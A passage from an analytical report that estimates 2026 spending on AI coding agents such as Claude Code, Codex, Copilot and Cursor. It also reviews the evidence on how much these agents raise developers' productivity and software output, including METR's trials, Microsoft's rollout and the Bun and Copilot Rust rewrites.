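Many articles nevertheless say that Claude Code brings in 50% to 60% of Anthropic's revenue. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* is typical, crediting the estimate only to unnamed "reporting" from the spring. The same article gives the February figures, and for Claude Code to go from those to even half of the $47 billion run rate in late May, its revenue would have had to grow more than ninefold in under four months, while revenue from everything else Anthropic sells only doubled. That isn't impossible, since Claude Code's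 revenue had just grown 2.5-fold in about three months, but a claim of such rapid growth needs a better source.

If Claude Code's share of the total has stayed at 18%, its run rate at the end of October was roughly $14.5 billion. If its run rate instead kept multiplying by 2.5 every three months after February, it reached roughly $33 billion, or 41% of the total. The second assumption is generous, since the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. Other products are growing as well. Anthropic writes in the prospectus that customers have adopted Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, faster than they adopted Claude Code at the same stage.

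A "Claude Code share" is also narrower than a "coding share", which includes Anthropic's income from selling models to tool makers and to companies that have built their own coding agents. Writers often switch between the two terms, which can make estimates of different things look inconsistent.

### The other products

*Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO* (2026), an anonymous and rather weak source, gives OpenAI's Codex 5 million weekly users in June 2026. Turning this into revenue requires a guess about price, which is harder because OpenAI includes Codex in ChatGPT subscriptions. If all 5 million paid $20 a month and the whole fee counted as coding, the total would be $1.2 billion a year. At an average of $100 a month, it would be $6 billion. Counting the whole fee overstates coding revenue from the many subscribers who would pay for ChatGPT without Codex, but counting none of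 it would leave out people who subscribe mainly to program.

There is a better count for GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft told investors in January 2026 had 4.7 million paying subscribers. The main plans then cost between $10 and $39 a month, so the subscriptions were worth between $0.6 billion and $2.2 billion a year, or $1.1 billion at the $19 price of the standard business plan. This calculation is less reliable after GitHub's move to usage-based billing in June, because revenue no longer depends only on the number of subscribers and the price of their plans.

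Cursor, now called Grok Build, announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. Its competitor Anthropic has since increased its own annualized revenue about ninefold, so Cursor's year-old figure is better read as a minimum than as a current estimate.

| Product | Latest figure | Date | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Anthropic products | $17.0 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Recognized revenue | Rijo |
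| All Anthropic products | $81 billion | October 31, 2026 | Run rate | Ehsan |
| Claude Code | Over $2.5 billion | February 2026 | Run rate | Morningstar |
| Codex | 5 million weekly | June 2026 | Users | *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO* |
| GitHub Copilot | 4.7 million | January 2026 | Paying subscribers | Microsoft |
| Cursor (Grok Build) | Over $1 billion | November 2025 | Run rate | The company |

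Adding up the dollar figures in the last column, as some market estimates do, would combine numbers from dates up to a year apart and leave out Codex and Copilot. A total would also need an estimate for products with smaller sales, including Google's coding tools, Devin, Replit and Lovable.

### What surveys can add

The most cited survey of buyers comes from Menlo Ventures, which questioned 495 US business decision-makers in November 2025. Menlo put Anthropic's share at 40% of business spending on language models and 54% of spending on coding, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and benefits when the company looks dominant, so an analyst shouldn't rely on the survey alone. The survey also covers only US businesses and predates most of the growth that the prospectus describes.

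Other data give very different shares because they count different things. According to figures Axios cites from Ramp, which handles business payments, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO* gives Ramp's shares as 34% for Anthropic and 32% for OpenAI, but calls Anthropic's a share of spending and OpenAI's a share of subscriptions. Axios's description is more plausible. In a count of customers, a business that pays both companies counts for both, and one that spends $200 a month counts as much as one that spends $2 million.

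The same anonymous article cites CostHawk data in which Anthropic accounts for 89% of the tokens businesses use. That share probably reflects which businesses CostHawk tracks. Even a perfect token count would be a poor measure of revenue, because token prices differ greatly between models.

Reports of spending per developer need similar care. AI Tool Briefing reports that large customers spend $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer. But in Anthropic's figures, the heaviest 5% of Claude Code users on the Enterprise plan average at most about $1,500 a month. AI Tool Briefing's range may be right for some companies that buy directly and pay by usage, but multiplying it by the number of developers worldwide would greatly overstate the market.

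### Counting each dollar once

The earlier $100 example showed how one payment can appear in several companies' revenue. Sales through marketplaces complicate this further.

Suppose an employer spends $300 on coding agents. It pays $100 to a tool maker, $100 directly to Anthropic for Claude Code and $100 for Claude Code through Amazon's marketplace. The tool maker pays Anthropic $60 to use its models. Anthropic pays Amazon a $15 marketplace fee and $130 for computing.

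| Company | Revenue it reports |
|---|---|
| Tool maker | $100 |
| Anthropic | $260 |
| Amazon | $145 |
| Sum | $505 |

The employer spent $300, so the sum overstates the market by about two-thirds. An analyst can get the right total by counting only what final buyers pay for each product, $100 for the tool and $200 for Claude Code, or by adding the $40 that the tool maker kept to Anthropic's $260. The usual mistake is to add tool makers' full sales to Anthropic's entire coding revenue, which already includes what tool makers pay Anthropic.

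Anthropic's five largest customers pose the same risk. If any of them make coding tools, part of their $8.3 billion appears again in what they charge developers. Counting Claude Code revenue, rather than all of Anthropic's coding revenue, avoids this double counting.

### A range for current spending

The estimate below counts what final buyers pay for each product, annualized at the late October 2026 rate. The only recent company figure is the $81 billion used to estimate the Claude Code line. The rest involves judgment, and the central column shows the values that seem most reasonable, not published figures.

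| Product | Low | Central | High | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $14.5 billion | $24 billion | $49 billion | 18%, 30% or 60% of Anthropic's run rate |
| Codex | $1 billion | $5 billion | $12 billion | 5, 8 or 10 million users at $20, $50 or $100 a month |
| GitHub Copilot | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | January subscribers, with growth since in the two higher cases |
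| Cursor (Grok Build) | $1 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion | No growth since November 2025, or three- or sixfold growth |
| Others | $1 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion | Allowance |
| Total | $18 billion | $36.5 billion | $76 billion | |

The full span is too wide, because the products are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. Claude Code affects the total most. Raising its share from 18% to 60%, with the other products at their central values, raises the total from $27 billion to $61 billion. A defensible range for spending on coding agents is therefore about $25–60 billion a year, with a central estimate in the upper $30 billions.

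The top of that range is doubtful. At the $218 a month in the earlier example, Claude Code revenue of $49 billion would require nearly 19 million users, almost four times the number who used Codex each week in June. Even the central figure of $24 billion would require about 9 million. Companies that run agents without a developer at the keyboard could account for some of the difference, as could higher spending outside the Enterprise plan. But the user numbers fit a share of 30% more easily than one of 60%.

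Menlo's survey provides a rough check. If Claude Code's $24 billion were the 54% market share that the survey gives Anthropic, the whole market would be $44 billion, somewhat above the central estimate. If Menlo's stake in Anthropic led it to overstate that share, the market would be larger still. The check is weak because the survey is a year old and its coding category is wider than Claude Code.

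These figures are annualized rates, and buyers have not yet spent this much in a year. Anthropic's recognized revenue for the twelve months to September was about 44% of its October run rate. If the same ratio holds for the whole market, customers paid about $16 billion for coding agents over the past year, with a range of $11–26 billion. Sellers that grew more slowly than Anthropic would have higher ratios, so the true figure may be somewhat larger.

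At the current pace, customers' annual spending on coding agents is about 14% of the $257 billion a year needed to repay the four largest hyperscalers' 2026 capital expenditure, under the earlier example's assumptions. That is the central estimate, and the range is 10% to 23%. Publishing Claude Code's revenue would narrow that range more than better data on all the other products combined.

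## Measuring whether coding agents make developers more productive

The effect of coding agents on developers' output is harder to measure than the amount customers pay for them. The effect is the difference between what a developer did with an agent and what the same developer would have done in the same weeks without it. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done, so each method of measurement substitutes something else for it.

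| Method | What replaces the missing comparison | What it shows well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The developer's own guess | What people believe, across many kinds of work | The guess can be wrong even about the direction |
| Laboratory task | Other people doing the same exercise without the tool | Cause and effect on that exercise | The exercise may not resemble paid work |
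| Randomized trial on real work | Tasks or people that chance assigned to go without AI | Cause and effect on real work | Expensive, and people may refuse to go without |
| Before-and-after data | Earlier output, or the output of non-users | Thousands of developers over months | Adopters may differ from everyone else |

The size of a reported gain also depends on whether the study reports time or output. If tasks take 18% less time, a developer can finish 22% more of them in a day, because 1 ÷ 0.82 is 1.22.

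### From a short exercise to paid work

The most repeated figure in this field, that AI makes programmers 55% faster, comes from a single two-hour exercise. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, traces it to an experiment in which GitHub's own researchers randomly assigned 95 developers to write a web server in JavaScript with or without GitHub Copilot. The random assignment makes the result good evidence about that exercise.

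A measured speedup on coding tasks is much weaker evidence about a whole working week, because developers do many things besides writing code. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) puts code-related tasks at 30–40% of the time spent on a software project. If coding takes 35% of a project and a tool halves the coding time, the project takes 17.5% less time, and a team can finish about 21% more projects in the same time.

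Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all. The experiments tested tools from before agents, so 26% is a useful past benchmark but not an estimate for 2026.

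### The 2025 slowdown

By contrast, a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 found that tasks took experienced developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Sixteen developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI, and the developers recorded their screens.

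The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They were wrong by roughly 40 percentage points, and wrong about the direction.

Too little practice with the tools might explain the slowdown. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes one of the trial's authors, who accepted that some skills may come only after hundreds of hours of use. But the author also pointed out that heavy users might get worse at working without AI, which would raise the measured gain even if the tools were no better.

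Models can now complete much longer tasks than they could in early 2025, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. But the developers also misjudged their own speed, and that still matters because much of the evidence on AI and productivity comes from asking people.

### Why self-reports run high

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, a quarter of them software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

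Coding agents speed up tasks by more than they increase the value of developers' work, because people do more of whatever becomes easy. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. If the researcher would have skipped the dashboard without the agent, the benefit is a dashboard worth an hour's effort, not two days saved. Epoch AI gives the same reason for treating its estimates of time saved with Codex as upper bounds. METR had a language model estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken without AI, and got time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its own staff. It also called that range a soft upper bound.

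Even the survey's lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may be more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 misjudgment, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

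Company surveys often have similar problems. *Empirical Insights* reports sending six surveys to 500 participants and getting 405 of a possible 3,000 responses. METR objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. Surveys are good for finding out where developers think agents help, but they are a poor basis for estimating the percentage change in productivity.

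### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started another trial in August 2025 to see what newer tools had changed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the trial didn't give a usable answer. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
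|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, found posts presenting the results as an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from the ten returning developers alone, and METR had warned readers not to rely on it.

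The main problem was selection bias, meaning that the developers and tasks in the study differed from those left out in ways that affected the result. Some developers declined to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One wrote that they avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

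Keeping tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial lowers its estimate of the time saved. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps 20 of the 40 faster tasks out of the trial, it covers 80 tasks and measures a saving of 12.5%. If the developer keeps out all 40, the trial measures no saving.

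METR's data fit this explanation, though only loosely. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers had the most reason to keep those tasks out of the experiment.

Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR concluded that its data were unreliable and that its estimates were probably a lower bound. It thought developers were probably getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

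### Trials that avoid the refusals

Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from choosing which work to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone in the pilot had AI, so the result shows how much one model improved on another at a task with a clear score, not the gain over working without AI.

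Researchers can also recruit people who haven't started using agents and so have little to give up. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes such a trial with social scientists, in which 400 randomly chosen participants received Claude Code. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

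In the same study, researchers who had taken up coding agents on their own produced more than those who hadn't, but researchers given access at random did not gain the same advantage. This suggests that productive people adopted the tools sooner, so comparing voluntary adopters with non-adopters can mislead. However, six months is a short time to finish a paper, and access increased AI use only modestly. In the group with Claude Code, 42% used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

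### Microsoft's 2026 rollout

The most direct evidence on 2026 agents in paid software work comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January 5 to April 29. The engineers could use Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents controlled by typing in a command window. The study period ended shortly before Microsoft announced it would withdraw most Claude Code licenses.

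A plain before-and-after comparison would credit the agents with anything else that changed in January. The authors instead used a synthetic control, an artificial comparison group that imitates the adopters:

1. They took engineers who used either agent in the first week of the rollout and calculated how many pull requests they had merged per day over the previous 461 days.
2. They split a sample of engineers who never used either agent into ten random groups and calculated the same series for each.
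3. A statistical model learned how to predict the adopters' series from the other ten.
4. The model then predicted what the adopters would have merged after January 5 without the agents.

The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the model predicted they would have otherwise, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. Microsoft's engineers had already had Copilot in their code editors for several years, so this increase is on top of any gain from the older tools.

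The authors also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the rollout had begun on October 6, 2025. A sound method should find no effect at a false date, and theirs found −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. This makes it less likely that adopters were already pulling ahead of their colleagues, but it can't rule out a difference that began in January. For example, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* describes how a developer could install Claude Code because they have decided to start a new project. The project would then explain some of the extra output.

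The gain was larger in weeks when engineers used the agents more. Compared with their own weeks without an agent, engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more. This comparison controls for differences in skill between engineers, but not for changes in their work from week to week. An engineer with a lot of straightforward code to write that week has more reason to use an agent and would merge more pull requests even without one. The paper therefore describes the pattern as an association.

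All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they disclose that this may have influenced the study. Their conflict of interest is most direct in the comparison between Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Engineers merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The authors suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft's systems better. Because the tools weren't randomly assigned, the comparison doesn't reliably show which agent is better.

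### Whether the gains last

Early gains can come from novelty or from a backlog of easy jobs. Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe a study by He and colleagues, which found that open-source projects produced more commits and lines of code after adopting Cursor, but that the increase faded in the second month and was gone by the third.

At Microsoft, the gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. The intervals around the two estimates overlap widely, so the drop of about a third could be chance. But four months of noisy data aren't enough to rule out a slow decline.

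Murphy-Hill and colleagues think the contrast with the Cursor results is real. The Microsoft engineers used newer and more autonomous tools. Microsoft's study also followed a fixed group of engineers, whereas the Cursor study, by He and colleagues, measured whole projects. A project's average gain can shrink as less enthusiastic developers start using a tool, even if the early users keep all of their gains.

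Agarwal and colleagues used a method similar to He and colleagues' to study coding agents, in projects that mostly adopted them in spring and summer 2025. Commits rose by an average of 36% in projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, but by only 3% in projects that had already used an AI code editor. The 3% estimate comes from only 117 projects, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from about −14% to 23%. It therefore doesn't show that experienced AI users gain nothing from agents, though it seems to conflict with Microsoft's result, since Microsoft's engineers also had AI in their editors.

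Its evidence on quality is more worrying. Measured code complexity rose by 35% in projects new to AI and 43% in the others. Complex code takes longer to change, so extra work later may offset part of an early gain. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) likewise found that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

### Why headline numbers cannot be averaged

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used about five. They decided against combining the effects statistically because the studies differed so much in their tasks, participants and measures. Results based on opinions were mostly positive, but objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative ones.

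The studies in this table show the difficulty.

| Study | Tools | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's exercise | Early Copilot | Speed on one task | 55% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | Pre-agent assistants | Tasks completed | 26% more |
| METR, early 2025 | Early-2025 tools | Time per task | 19% longer |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2025 agents | Commits per project | 3% or 36% more |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | 2026 agents | Merged pull requests per engineer | 24% more |
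| METR's survey | Early-2026 tools | Self-reported value | 1.4 to 2 times |

An average of these results would mix different tools, people and meanings of "productive", and would depend mostly on the choice of studies. Results can differ between companies even when the same researchers study the same product. In an earlier paper, Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

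Counts of code need the most adjustment. In a July 2026 analysis, METR considered what an eightfold rise in code per contributor at Anthropic would mean for researchers' overall output. Its model treats that output as a combination of coding and other work:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here U is the multiple by which overall output rises, M the multiple for code, g the speedup in coding per hour, β coding's share of the work before AI, and σ how easily extra code can replace other work. Suppose coding was a third of the work and σ is 2. Then producing eight times as much code (M = 8) requires a fourfold speedup in coding per hour (g = 4) and only doubles overall output (U = 2). When σ is 1, the formulas reduce to U = M^β, and the same increase in code also doubles output. In that case, U would be about 1.7 if coding was a quarter of the work and 2.8 if it was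 half.

The pace of AI research is a separate measure from developer productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main result was about twice the previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. This doesn't mean each developer does twice as much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

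### A range for developers using 2026 agents

Microsoft's study is the best starting point because it covers current agents, real work and observed output. Its central estimate of 24% more merged pull requests could be too high because engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, or too low for late 2026 because models have improved since April. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to justify changing the estimate much, so about 25% is a reasonable working figure for developers who use agents regularly.

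The central estimate needs a wide range around it. The low case of 10% takes the bottom of Microsoft's interval and allows for some self-selection. The high case of 50% assumes that most developers could match the gain Microsoft's engineers had in the weeks they used the tools most. All three figures are gains over earlier AI tools, not over working without AI.

The working figure would overstate the gain across an entire workforce, because some developers rarely use agents. Suppose a company has 100 developers who each merge ten pull requests a month, and 60 of them use agents regularly. If agents raise their output by 25%, those 60 add 150 pull requests to the company's monthly 1,000, a rise of 15%. The low and high cases give rises of 6% and 30%. Individual developers may gain far more, especially the enthusiasts missing from METR's trial, but the evidence that a typical developer's output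 has doubled comes mainly from self-reports.

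## Tracing extra code to released and used software

Merged pull requests measure only code, so a 25% rise in them earns nothing unless developers release the software and people use it. Demirer and colleagues followed public code through these later steps and found that most of the gain was lost.

### Following code from writing to release

The study covers more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone and submit a pull request. It combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's confidential data on Copilot use. It identifies Claude Code users by searching public projects for CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that the agent reads.

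Their method is a matched event study, which compares people before and after an event with similar people who did not experience it.

1. For each developer, the authors found the date on which the developer first used a tool.
2. They paired the developer with someone who never adopted any of the tools, had opened a pull request at the same time one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks.
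3. They divided each person's weekly output by that person's own average over those 11 weeks.
4. They compared the pairs 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, by which time the burst of activity that comes with any new tool had passed.

By 2025, many developers whose public work showed no trace of AI were probably using it privately. Comparing adopters with them would have understated the effect, a problem avoided by taking the comparison group from a year earlier.

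| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

With interactive agents alone, developers wrote 741% more lines of code and opened 65% more pull requests, but their projects issued only 20% more releases. The last column adds the other three, although no single group of developers went through all three stages. Its 30% increase in releases is the sum of 10% among developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and 20% among those who adopted interactive agents in 2025. Autonomous agents add nothing because they can't issue releases themselves.

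The 65% for pull requests is far above the 24% in Microsoft's rollout. One likely reason is that Demirer and colleagues average the percentage changes of individual developers, which gives occasional programmers a lot of weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

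### How firm the release figure is

The evidence for a rise in releases is much weaker than the evidence for a rise in commits. The same method was also tested on Docker, a tool without AI that packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits, and their projects issued 12% more releases. Docker may have caused some of that increase, and some may have occurred because people adopt tools when they are about to be busy. The 109% rise in commits with interactive agents is too large for busyness to explain. The 20% rise in releases is only 8 percentage points above Docker's, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be zero.

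Other aspects of the measure make it too low. A percentage change could be calculated only for developers whose projects had issued a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which was 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters. The figure therefore misses people who released something for the first time because of AI. A release also counts once whether it contains one new feature or five.

The study's most important limit is that it leaves out software that companies keep to themselves. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the study's method detects only 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent, because the rest used it only in private projects. Paid professional work is probably concentrated among the users it misses. Many company systems also change continuously and never have a numbered release to count.

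The results also describe tools that people adopted in 2025. Among early Claude Code users, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November. Repeating the study with late-2026 models would therefore probably show larger effects, at least on code.

### New apps and their users

To see whether extra software reaches users, Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces and measured how much people used them in their first three months. They used ratings for Apple's store, which doesn't publish downloads.

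| Marketplace | New programs a month | Use of new programs |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | From 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 in April 2026 | Roughly flat |
| Google Play | From 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000, after years of decline | Roughly flat |
| Chrome Web Store | From 5,000 in 2023 to about 13,000 | Falling, as before |
| SourceForge | No acceleration | No increase |

The share of new apps on Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The authors conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching users, but the number that do reach some users may still have grown. If monthly launches doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the monthly number with at least ten ratings would have risen from 10,500 to 14,000.

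Flat use could mean that the additional apps are poor, or that people have no more time for apps than before and can't find the good ones. The authors can't tell these explanations apart. Three months is also a short time for an app to become known.

The seller of a coding agent initially earns as much from an unused app as from a popular one, because the app's maker pays for tokens before learning whether anyone wants it. Income from unused apps is less likely to last, because a maker with no users has no sales to fund more tokens, and hobbyists will spend only a limited amount. Marketplace data are weak evidence about business software, which companies mostly buy or build without an app store.

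### Why more code may add little output

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production function, a formula that relates output to the inputs it needs. Its basic form has two inputs, code and the human work that turns code into a finished product:

Y = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is finished software, C is code and H is human work such as review, testing and deciding what to release. Each is a multiple of its level before AI. The weight w sets how much output depends on code. The elasticity of substitution, σ, again measures how easily code can replace other work. When σ is near zero, the scarcer input alone determines output, just as a factory with a thousand car bodies but only ten engines can build only ten cars.

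The authors estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose that the two inputs have equal weights and that human work stays the same:

- Twice the code: [0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1.21, or 21% more output
- Ten times the code: [0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1.26, or 26% more
- Unlimited code: 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, also 26% more

The equal weights are only illustrative. The first doubling provides most of the possible gain, and any further code mainly adds to the backlog of unchecked code. Customers on usage-based pricing still pay for it.

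The ceiling depends heavily on σ. With the same equal weights, the gains are:

| Elasticity (σ) | Twice the code | Ten times the code | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 155% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | No limit |

METR's calculation for Anthropic used values of 1 and 2, so it allowed much larger gains from the same rise in code. The estimate of 0.25 is rough. The paper calls the exercise suggestive because it fits the formula to the autocomplete results alone and assumes that the same two numbers apply at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases.

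The paper's best-fitting weight on code was 0.75, not 0.5. With that weight, unlimited code would raise output by 59% over one step, but would raise releases by at most about 9% over five successive steps. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%. If that increase is real and the fitted model is roughly right, agents must be doing more than supplying code. The paper draws the same conclusion from the earlier steps, where files, commits and pull requests all rose by much more than the model predicts.

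### Whether agents can take over review and testing

The 26% ceiling assumes that people do the later work at their old pace. If agents help the same people review and test 50% more, a tenfold increase in code raises output by 89% in the equal-weights example. Modest help with review can therefore raise output more than another large increase in code.

Companies can also move people to the stages where work is piling up. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to make development teams smaller and put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software. Reassigning people takes time, and some of the work depends on knowledge that only certain employees have.

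The best-documented case of agents reviewing code on a large scale is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025.

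Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it for faults. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner read much of the code but mainly supervised the process, changing the instructions when the same mistake kept appearing.

The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, before Sumner merged it. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has fixed. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one fixes, and he measured speed gains of 2% to 5%.

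Agents did work here that human reviewers would otherwise have done. But success was unusually well defined, because the agents could see from the old program what every part should do and use the tests to check it. A team building a new product must first decide what the product should do, which can't be settled by testing.

The later steps also took longer than the coding, which took eleven days. Sumner estimated that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year. He merged the code on May 14, and Claude Code began running on it on June 17, about five weeks later. When Willison checked on July 19, more than nine weeks after the merge, the Rust version had no numbered release outside Bun's test channel. The time from merge to general release had not shrunk as much as the coding time.

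### Projects that were too large to start

A study of existing projects can miss software that nobody would have attempted without agents, most clearly large rewrites. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version and the new one has to catch up. A rewrite that takes 11 days leaves little time for the old version to change.

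The model use for Bun's rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Sumner says that the team would never have had three engineers spend a year on the rewrite, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. The net benefit is therefore the value of a more reliable Bun minus $165,000. Nobody has measured that benefit, and it could be more or less than the $585,000 the rewrite would have saved compared with employing three engineers for a year, assuming each costs $250,000.

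GitHub's rewrite of the program that runs its Copilot agent is similar. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a project of this size, 800,000 lines of production code, wasn't affordable before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that it took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with human review, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. That averages about 6,250 lines per pull request, which is a lot for a person to check closely.

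Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens. The $120,000 covers only the tokens, so adding the engineer's salary, the reviewers' time and the cost of the tests would give a better estimate of what another company would have to spend.

Both cases show that agents can create demand for work that companies used to avoid, but they don't show much about revenue. Anthropic owns Bun, and Microsoft owns GitHub, so both projects used AI that the owner sells. The amounts are also small compared with the investment. At $165,000 each, about 6,000 rewrites a year would bring in $1 billion, and a company that has moved a program to a new language has no reason to do it again the next year.

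Engineer's Codex (2026) reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that other companies, including Shopify, X and Discord, are starting such projects, but warns that rewrites have usually made engineers feel productive without improving the product. Customers rarely pay more for a program because its developers rewrote it in another programming language.

New products are a better test of whether large projects can bring in money. In OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, three engineers used Codex to build a codebase of about a million lines in five months, starting with no human-written code. Their 1,500 pull requests show that agents can sustain a large project started from scratch, but counts of lines and pull requests don't measure users or sales.

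*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) examines a more ambitious project, the Craft suite, which is an open-source attempt to recreate 12 programs including Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. In 12 days its contributors produced 2.6 million lines of code, with AI credited on at least 61% of commits. But the project's own plans describe nine of the programs as alpha versions and three as even earlier, and rate the typical program as 50% ready for real work. The project's files had more than 4 million downloads, but that count includes automatic updates and doesn't show how many people stopped paying for the original programs.

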